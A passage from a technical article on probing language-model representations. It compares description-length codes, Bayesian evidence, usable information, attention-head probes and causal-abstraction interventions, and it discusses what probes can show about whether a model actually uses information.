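|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,400 | 52,600 | 65,500 |

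With 461 words, ELMo's non-contextual word vectors have the shortest code. With the larger dataset, they have by far the longest.

The area also includes early losses. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Whitney and colleagues compared raw pixels with features from a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and regenerate the images. With 31,936 images, the probe on raw pixels had the lower loss (0.10 against 0.13). The autoencoder features still had the shorter description length (4,898 against 5,002) because their probe had learned faster at the start.

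An artificial example from the same paper shows how large the effect can get. Each input consists of $d$ random bits, and its label depends on whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the correct label with some random errors, and the other is the raw bits. Let $d$ be 100 and the error rate 10 percent:

- **Noisy labels.** The probe can do no better than trust the noisy label, which costs about 0.47 bits per example forever.
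- **Raw bits.** A probe that solves the system of equations exactly pays one bit for each example that tells it something new about the subset. After 100 such examples it knows the subset and never pays again.

The noisy labels have the shorter description up to 213 examples, and the raw bits have the shorter one from then on. (The probe has to be an equation solver. An ordinary MLP trained by gradient descent would be very unlikely to find the rule.)

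### Surplus description length and ε sample complexity

Whitney and colleagues ask the researcher to say in advance what counts as solving the task, by naming a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the loss. They then measure the cost of reaching it. If $L(i)$ is the expected loss after training on $i$ examples, surplus description length is

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

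and ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples for which $L(n) \leq \varepsilon$. Both stop growing once the probe is good enough, so more data can't change them.

With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, C's surplus in the worked example is 150 bits from the first block, 50 from the second and 20 from the third, for a total of 220. D's total is 580 bits. At the dataset sizes in the table, C reaches the tolerance with 400 words and D with 800.

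The measures can also show that there isn't enough data to draw a conclusion. With 461 words and a tolerance of 0.1, none of the three ELMo layers reached the target, so Whitney and colleagues give only lower bounds. With 474,838 words, the surplus was 2,765 nats for the first layer and 7,070 for the second, and the word vectors still hadn't reached the target.

But the tolerance can change the ranking, just as dataset size did. In the example with 100 random bits, a tolerance of 0.5 bits gives the noisy labels a surplus of zero and the raw bits about 50. A tolerance of 0.1 gives the raw bits about 90 and the noisy labels an infinite surplus, because their loss never falls that low. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the tolerance. That makes the choice public and repeatable, which is better than relying on whatever size the treebank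 happens to be.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid the tolerance by subtracting the loss that the final model achieves on test data:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \text{online code length} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

If the final probe on C also leaves 0.3 bits per word on new data, its excess is 580 − 240 = 340 bits. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. The measure alone would be a poor way to rank representations, because excess is near zero both for a probe that learns nothing and for one that had nothing left to learn.

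Other recent work treats the same kind of gap as a measure of complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the area between the loss curve and the final loss as the description length of the trained model, so simpler models are those that learn quickly. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) compares the length of the online code with the number of bits needed to encode the training labels under the final model, and treats the extra bits in the online code as a complexity penalty.

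### Letting the probe change with the data

Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that all these measures depend on which probe the researcher trains, and they suggest combining several probes. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) did this for image representations in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, using linear probes and MLPs of up to seven hidden layers. For each new label, they mix the predictions of all the probes, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. The weights can shift as data accumulate, because a small probe often does best with few examples and a larger one with many. Switching between probes adds to the code length, but this addition grows only with the logarithm of the dataset size.

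This removes the need to pick one probe for every representation. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on labeled images ranked third of six representations on average over 19 datasets with linear probes, fifth with the best MLPs, and last with switching, although several of these gaps are not statistically significant.

Switching still gives a single total for a given dataset size. To show how quickly the probes learn, Li and colleagues plot another curve, of cumulative loss against the number of examples. On PatchCamelyon, a collection of medical images, a network trained from scratch overtook a linear probe on pretrained features after about 150,000 examples.

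### Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, start from a different question. Instead of asking what a representation contains, they ask how well it prepares a probe for a task before the probe has seen any labels. They measure this by the evidence, which is the probability that a probe with random weights would produce exactly the correct labels. For a representation with vectors $\mathbf{h}$ and a probe specification $P$, it is

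$$p(\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{h}, P) = \int p(\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{h}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid P)\; d\theta$$

Each specification fixes the probe's architecture and the prior over its weights $\theta$. A representation's score is the highest evidence that any specification in an agreed set achieves on it.

The evidence penalizes probes that are too rigid or too flexible, as a small example shows. Ten words with yes-or-no labels can be labeled in 1,024 ways. Suppose a rigid probe can produce only 2 of these labelings, a moderate one 16 and a very flexible one all 1,024, and each probe gives equal probability to every labeling it can produce. If the correct labeling is among the 16 but not the 2, the evidence is 0 for the rigid probe, 1/16 for the moderate one and 1/1,024 for the flexible one. The flexible probe can produce the correct labeling, but it gives that labeling little probability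 because it divides its probability among all the others too.

The evidence is closely related to description length. Its negative logarithm is a length in bits, which is 4 for the moderate probe and 10 for the flexible one. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) write the evidence as a product of probabilities, each predicting one data point from all the earlier ones. This is the online code, except that each prediction averages over all plausible weights instead of using one trained probe. The objection about dataset size therefore applies to the evidence too, although Immer and colleagues don't test for it.

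The experiments covered 28 tasks. The tasks for individual words were part of speech, tense, number and case, and the task for pairs of words was dependency arc labeling. The languages were English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese. Four further tasks used whole English sentences. The probes were linear models and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, with adjustable weight decay.

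Random vectors never scored higher than pretrained ones. This is an easy test to pass, because Immer and colleagues drew a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, so the vectors didn't identify the word. Their "word identity" vectors, which correspond to the random baseline in Pareto probing, scored higher than the fully random ones, as they should.

On the word-level and arc-level tasks, the best probe was usually non-linear for every representation except random vectors, where it was a linear probe that probably just guessed the most common label. Immer and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't choose linear probes just because they seem simple. They also found that a linear probe on BERT can overfit. When they trained one on German parts of speech with weak weight decay, its loss was clearly higher on test data than on training data. Pimentel and colleagues had expected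 their linear probes to underfit. The difference may come partly from the data, since Immer and colleagues made sure that no test word occurred in training.

Google's language model T5 did best on all four sentence tasks. On two of them, though, every representation did best with a linear probe and scored little higher than random vectors. Immer and colleagues suspect that these probes made little use of the representations, which were plain averages of the word vectors.

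### Is fastText really better than BERT?

The comparison between fastText and multilingual BERT had puzzled Pimentel and colleagues. FastText had higher evidence on tense and, in Turkish, on every word-level task. BERT had higher evidence on case in every language except Turkish, and on arc labeling in all languages.

In Pareto probing's Turkish results, fastText won on part-of-speech tagging and BERT won on arc labeling under all three complexity measures, so two quite different scores agree. Pimentel and colleagues had treated fastText's lead as a sign that part-of-speech tagging was an inadequate task. The agreement suggests that the lead reflects a real difference between the representations, at least in Turkish.

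Immer and colleagues suggest this may be because Turkish builds words by adding one ending after another, which suits how fastText builds a word's vector from its fragments.

The finding applies only to properties that a word's form reveals, so it doesn't show that fastText encodes more grammar than BERT in general. Both studies also used the same multilingual BERT instead of a model trained only on Turkish. The ranking for Basque and Finnish remains unsettled, because it changed with the complexity measure in Pareto probing and Immer and colleagues didn't test either language.

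Nobody can compute the integral exactly for an MLP, so Immer and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution over plausible weights with a bell curve around the trained ones. Lotfi and colleagues argue that evidence computed this way is poorly suited to choosing neural network architectures, and that it can even be negatively correlated with accuracy on new data. A vague prior makes the early predictions bad and the evidence low, even if the probe then learns quickly and ends up excellent. They partly fix this by counting only the predictions made after the model has seen some of the data. Their criticism most directly weakens the result about non-linear probes, because Immer and colleagues chose the number of layers by approximate evidence.

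### Priors against complexity measures

Immer and colleagues object that Pareto probing depends on an arbitrary choice of complexity measure, while their own method needs no such measure. Pimentel and colleagues object that description length also depends on an arbitrary choice, because a researcher can adjust the prior to favor particular probes.

The objection about priors applies fully to the variational code. If the prior puts half of its probability on the exact weights of a trained probe, that probe takes one bit to send, however elaborate it is. Nobody would accept this prior, but no sharp line separates it from a reasonable one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the same point about codes in general, that a model's description can be short under one code and very long under another.

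The objection applies only partly to Bayesian evidence. Lotfi and colleagues approximate the evidence as the probability of the data under the best weights, multiplied by a penalty. For a single weight, the penalty is the width of its plausible range after training divided by the width of its prior. If training narrows a weight from a range of 10 to a range of 0.1, the penalty is 0.01, which lowers the log evidence by 6.6 bits. A prior ten times as wide lowers it by another 3.3 bits for the same fit, or by 33,000 bits over 10,000 such weights.

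Immer and colleagues remove most of this freedom by choosing the strength of the weight decay, and so the width of the prior, to maximize the evidence for each representation. This also solves a problem with the nuclear norm. Doubling all the vectors doesn't change the best achievable evidence, because a prior half as wide on the weights that read them gives every probe function the same probability as before. The researcher still chooses the bell-curve shape of the prior and the list of architectures.

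The online code avoids the objection because it needs no prior over weights. Pimentel and colleagues note that it can compare any kinds of probe, since it uses only their predicted probabilities. But the training procedure takes the place of the prior, because the starting weights, learning rate and probe size all affect how quickly the probe learns, and so how many bits the early blocks take.

The objection about complexity measures is correct as far as it goes. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure affects what a researcher finds, as it did for Basque and Finnish. But Immer and colleagues are wrong to treat their own method as free of such choices. Their prior determines which probes count as simple, just as a complexity measure does. The table lists what each score leaves to the researcher:

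| Score | What the researcher must choose | Can the ranking change with dataset size? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto hypervolume | complexity measure and its bound | yes |
| Variational code | prior and probe architecture | yes |
| Online code | training procedure and block sizes | yes |
| Surplus description length | tolerance and training procedure | no, once the probe reaches the tolerance |
| Bayesian evidence | set of architectures and shape of the prior | yes |

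The hypervolume is in the table because it is also a single score and has the same weakness. Pareto probing's advantage over its rivals is the curve. For English parts of speech, a single score would rank one representation first and hide that, under the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors do best with simple probes and ALBERT does best with complex ones. Plotting the curves for several complexity measures also reveals disagreements, like the one over Finnish, that a single prior would resolve without showing.

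A single score is enough for a researcher who wants the best predictor for one dataset, and bits are a more natural unit for it than ranks or norms. The online code is also the easiest of these methods to adopt, since it only requires training an ordinary probe on growing portions of the data. That may be why description length is the most widely adopted. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses it, for instance, and it is the only one of the three proposals that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend in their discussion of probing classifiers in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

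That survey, from November 2026, advises researchers to prefer simple probes, compare them with probes on random representations, and consider description length when weighing accuracy against complexity. This advice doesn't mention Pareto probing, although Naomi Saphra co-wrote both works. The survey's reporting standards for probing studies include control tasks and results across several random seeds, but not description length or any other combined score.

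## Does an accurate, simple probe show that the model uses the information?

No. It shows that the probe can extract the information easily, but the probe isn't part of the model. As Belinkov points out, researchers train the two separately, and once they have saved the vectors, the model's original task plays no further role in the experiment. It helps to keep three claims apart:

- The information is present if the vectors reduce the uncertainty about the property at all, however hard it is to get at.
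- It is extractable by a given kind of function, such as a linear classifier or a component of the model, if a function of that kind could compute the property from the vectors.
- The model uses it if changing this information in the vectors would change the model's output.

A Pareto frontier is evidence of how easily probes can extract information from a model's vectors, because it gives the best accuracy that probes reached at each level of complexity. It adds little evidence about whether the information is present, since the information-theoretic argument already implies that BERT's vectors contain as much about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. It provides no evidence that the model uses the information, because the procedure doesn't include changing the vectors and recording what the model then does.

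Extractability is only weak evidence of use, because several studies that Belinkov reviews had conflicting results. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example. The property couldn't help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors. Yanai Elazar and colleagues deleted properties such as part of speech from a language model's vectors by repeatedly training a linear probe and removing the directions it relied on. Deleting a property that probes predicted accurately didn't always hurt the model's performance much. However, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's vectors, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. Charles Lovering and colleagues also found that the easier a property was to extract, as measured by description length,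 the more a model's predictions tended to follow it.

### Usable information

To make claims about extractability exact, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, rely on usable information, also called V-information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues had introduced two years earlier. It is like mutual information, except that only the probes in a chosen set $\mathcal{V}$ may do the extracting:

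$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) \qquad\quad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(T \mid R)\right]$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the set can reach with the representation, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest that any probe in the set can reach without the representation. Usable information equals mutual information if the set includes the true probabilities of the labels, and is lower otherwise.

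No linear probe can tell whether two numbers, each 1 or −1, differ. If all four combinations are equally likely and the label records whether the numbers differ, the numbers and the label share one bit of mutual information, but a linear probe can use none of it. If the next layer of the network replaces the two numbers with their absolute difference, the usable information rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays the same. Processing can therefore increase usable information, so this measure can rank representations that have equal mutual information with the label.

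When complexity is measured by rank, the frontier for linear probes is close to a plot of usable information. The set of probes with rank 5 or less contains the set with rank 4 or less, and so on, so the curve shows how much more information probes can extract as the set grows, measured in accuracy rather than bits. It doesn't show which of these sets, if any, resembles something inside the model.

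### A probe that copies an attention head

Pimentel and colleagues propose the architectural bottleneck principle. To find out how much information a component of a model could extract, a researcher should use a probe with exactly the same architecture as that component. In most networks the last layer is linear with a softmax, so its probe should be linear too. This is a good reason to use linear probes on the last layer, but it doesn't apply to the layers below.

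They applied the principle to attention heads, the only components of a transformer such as BERT that combine information from different words. Their probe works in four steps:

1. A matrix $K$ reduces each word's 768 numbers to 64, and a second matrix $Q$ does the same with different weights. BERT's own heads also use 64.
2. Every pair of words gets a score, $s_{ij} = (K h_i)^\top (Q h_j)$.
3. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights $w_{ij}$. In BERT, these control how much each word's vector contributes to another's. In the probe, they serve as guesses about which words are linked.
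4. The probability of a whole dependency tree is the product of the weights of its links, divided by the sum of this product over all possible trees:

$$q(\text{tree} \mid h) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in \text{tree}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{tree}'} \prod_{(i,j) \in \text{tree}'} w_{ij}}$$

The English sentences in the data average 15 words, and a 15-word sentence has $15^{14}$ possible trees, or about 29 quadrillion. A theorem from graph theory gives the sum over all these trees without listing them.

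The probe starts with random $K$ and $Q$ and learns from Universal Dependencies trees while the language model stays frozen. To estimate the uncertainty about the tree without the representations, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on vectors that encode only each word's position. Information about the tree that comes from position alone therefore doesn't count as information from BERT, but it could contribute to BERT's lead over fastText in the parsing hypervolumes.

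These are the results for English:

| Model | Best layer | Bits one head could extract | Share of the estimated 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The 31.2 bits are an estimate of the mutual information, based on the best of many larger parsing probes. The estimate is the same for all three models, as the information-theoretic argument implies. An untrained network with BERT's architecture did much worse, so training must have made the trees easier to extract.

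When Pimentel and colleagues forced $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, which makes the probe similar to earlier structural probes, the best English result fell to 23 bits. With this small change, the score from "a" to "room" must equal the score from "room" to "a". Real attention heads have no such restriction, so the earlier probes underestimated what a head could do.

The researchers then put the attention weights of BERT's pretrained heads into the same tree formula and measured how many words ended up attached to the right word. No head produced weights that strongly resembled syntax trees. So although a head could recover most of the tree from the vectors in layer 7, apparently none of the pretrained heads does.

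BERT may still use syntax. Pimentel and colleagues note that several attention heads may share the work, each relying on part of the information. An attention head may also use syntax for something other than pointing each word to its syntactic head, and it need not follow the annotation scheme of Universal Dependencies. They describe the extractable amount of information as an upper bound on what the component does extract, and don't know how loose the bound is. The bound also applies to a single attention head, and a layer of BERT has twelve, which together might extract more than 28.0 bits.

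### Does the principle remove the choice of complexity?

The attention probe's scores depend on $K$ and $Q$ only through the product $K^\top Q$, a 768-by-768 matrix with a rank of at most 64. A Pareto frontier would show what such a probe achieves at every rank from 1 to 768, and the attention probe is one point on that curve. The architectural bottleneck principle sets the limit at 64 because BERT's own heads have that limit.

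So the researcher no longer has to choose between rank and nuclear norm, or decide where to cap the hypervolume, but still has to choose which component to copy. A larger component makes a more powerful probe. A copy of the last layer is a linear probe, while a copy of all the layers above the one being probed is most of a transformer and can extract nearly everything. The probe's accuracy then again reflects the information in the sentence rather than in the representation.

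Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They split the loss that a probe shows on test data into four parts:

$$\text{measured loss} = H(T \mid R) + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

The first term is the uncertainty that no probe could remove. The others come from the limits of the chosen set of probes ($\varepsilon_1$), imperfect training ($\varepsilon_2$) and the finite test set ($\varepsilon_3$). The principle is about $\varepsilon_1$. If the probe resembles all of BERT, $\varepsilon_1$ becomes small compared with $\varepsilon_2$, and the result mostly reflects how well the probe was trained. They warn that the analysis may then be vacuous.

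I still think choosing a component to copy is better than choosing a complexity measure, because facts about the model can settle the choice. BERT's heads compare 64 numbers per word, but no fact about BERT favors capping the nuclear norm at 400 rather than 700. However, copying a component makes it harder to compare models. FastText has no attention heads to copy. Two transformers with different head sizes would need different probes, so a difference in bits could come from the heads as well as the vectors. A frontier is therefore better for comparing representations than a copied component, which is better suited to testing what one model could do with its own vectors.

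### Testing use by intervention

To show that a model uses information, a researcher has to change the vectors and check whether the model's behavior changes as expected. Causal abstraction is a demanding version of this test. The researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables, then checks whether changing part of the model's vectors has the same effect on the model's output as changing one of those variables has on the algorithm's output.

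Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this test runs into the same trouble as probing. One of their tasks uses short texts that introduce two people, say Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other person's name. The test works like this:

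1. Run the model on the text and save its vectors at a middle layer.
2. Do the same for a second text, in which the first person named is the giver.
3. Transform both sets of vectors with an invertible function $\phi$, called the alignment map. Then overwrite half of the numbers from the first text with those from the second.
4. Undo the transformation and let the model finish the first text.
5. Check whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm gives with the changed variable, which is now "Kristi".

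The share of correct answers is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers train $\phi$ to maximize this accuracy while keeping the model frozen, much as they would train a probe. Most allow only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for the task passes the test perfectly on any network, given five assumptions:

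1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same vectors. The information-theoretic argument makes the same assumption, and Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability one for transformers with random starting weights.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's vectors makes the network give that answer.
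4. The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof uses the fact that real inputs produce only countably many vectors, out of uncountably many possible ones. The map $\phi$ can therefore give each real vector a code in which every number identifies the whole input. When the researcher swaps some numbers between two codes, the mixture still contains the information the algorithm needs to compute its answer. The inverse map then sends this mixture to an unused vector that makes the network give that answer. So $\phi$ carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only has to be able to output each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

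Because of the fifth assumption, the theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task. Without a swap, $\phi$ and its inverse cancel out, so such a network gives its usual wrong answers. But interchange intervention accuracy measures the outputs after a swap, and experiments show that it can be high even for these networks. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. They also worked, though less well, on the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

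Another experiment gives stronger evidence because the right answer was known in advance. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to store the intermediate results of one algorithm, "(X and Y) or (Y and Z)". A second algorithm, "Y and (X or Z)", always gives the same final answer but has different intermediate results. With a linear map, the test correctly identified the first algorithm, which fit the network's second layer perfectly, while the second scored only about 75 percent. The difference almost disappeared with a non-linear map.

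### The trade-off returns

The alignment map's complexity corresponds to a probe's complexity, and interchange intervention accuracy corresponds to a probe's accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before the model was trained. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only on the fully trained model.

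The trained and untrained models would look the same if we scored only the eight-layer map, but a curve over maps of different sizes shows the difference. This is also the argument for Pareto probing, which Sutter and colleagues list among the attempts to deal with the trade-off. They consider the problem unsolved because, once we give up linear maps, we have no principle for deciding how complex a map may be.

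The dilemma is less severe when the map has to generalize. In the main experiment, the same names could appear in the training and test texts. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the two sets, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, while on the trained model the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The maps that succeeded on the untrained model in the main experiment had probably learned something about particular names, just as a probe can memorize the part of speech of particular words.

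Limited capacity also keeps maps from doing everything the theorem allows. In a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one algorithm copies the first input and works out the rest at the end. A non-linear map fit this algorithm with over 99 percent accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but with no more than 55 percent on 1.28 million, where guessing gives about 50 percent. A perfect map exists, but the trained one was too small to memorize that many examples.

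Another option is to allow only linear maps, which makes sense only if models store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Sutter and colleagues see more evidence against linearity, but partly because they use the word differently. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this arrangement as non-linear, while the other paper treats the same research as evidence for linear features with several dimensions.

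Newer work hasn't resolved the issue. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes a test with extra safeguards, such as changing several variables at once, but concedes that a sufficiently complex map could still pass the test.

### Extractable and used variables in bracket sequences

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared extractability with use on a task where every relevant variable has an exact value. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to continue sequences of nested brackets such as "([]{})". To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open, called the top of the stack. Two other variables describe the structure: depth, the number of brackets currently open, and distance, the number of links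 between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

The researchers trained linear probes for depth and distance on the vectors from the final layer, then deleted the directions that the probes used. For comparison, they deleted equally many random directions. The top of the stack needed no trained probe, because the second layer's attention showed it directly. At a closing bracket, about 98 percent or more of the attention went to the matching opening bracket. To test whether the model used this link, they blocked it. The table gives the change in accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart, where 1 is perfect:

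| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 2 distance directions | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| Delete 8 distance directions | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| Delete 16 distance directions | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| Block attention to the top of the stack | −0.967 | −0.014 |

Deleting the depth direction had no effect in four harder versions of the task, even though linear probes explained 71 to 89 percent of the variation in depth in those versions. This is the study's best example of a simple, fairly accurate probe for information that the model doesn't seem to need. Distance is a poor example because its probe was inaccurate. On ordinary test sequences, the predicted and true distances had a correlation of only 0.35, and the probe's squared error was larger than it would have been from always predicting the average.

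The model may still use depth, however. The accuracy score measures whether the model chooses the right type of closing bracket, which doesn't require depth, so it wouldn't show whether the model uses depth for other predictions. In the training data, a sequence can end only at depth zero, and at the maximum depth the next symbol must be a closing bracket. A model that predicts these cases well has to track depth in some form, so testing those predictions might have given a different result.

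A small effect after deletion is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The model computes its next symbol from its final vectors, so these must contain the type of the bracket at the top of the stack, and a linear probe read it from them with 100 percent accuracy. But when Sharma and colleagues deleted the direction the probe had found, the model's accuracy fell far less than when they blocked the attention link. The model certainly uses this information, so enough of it must have survived in other directions to limit the drop.

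The model may also have used depth and distance earlier. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from the numbers that the second layer's attention head compares, attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that the head probably uses these directions to find the right bracket. But they report no comparison with removing random directions, and removing 8 to 32 of the head's 64 dimensions might do a lot of damage whatever those dimensions encode.

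Sharma and colleagues also varied the capacity of the depth probe. They limited it to the 8, 16 or 32 directions in which the vectors vary most, or let it use all directions with penalties of different strengths. Every version did worse on sequences that were longer or more deeply nested than those in training, so the decline didn't come from one overly flexible probe. The attention readout for the top of the stack, however, stayed nearly perfect on such sequences. It has no trained weights, so it would rank best on accuracy and complexity together. The interventions also confirmed most clearly that the model uses the information in this readout. This match between ease of extraction and use fits Lovering's finding that models tend to follow the properties that are easiest to extract, but a study of three variables in very small transformers can't establish a general rule.
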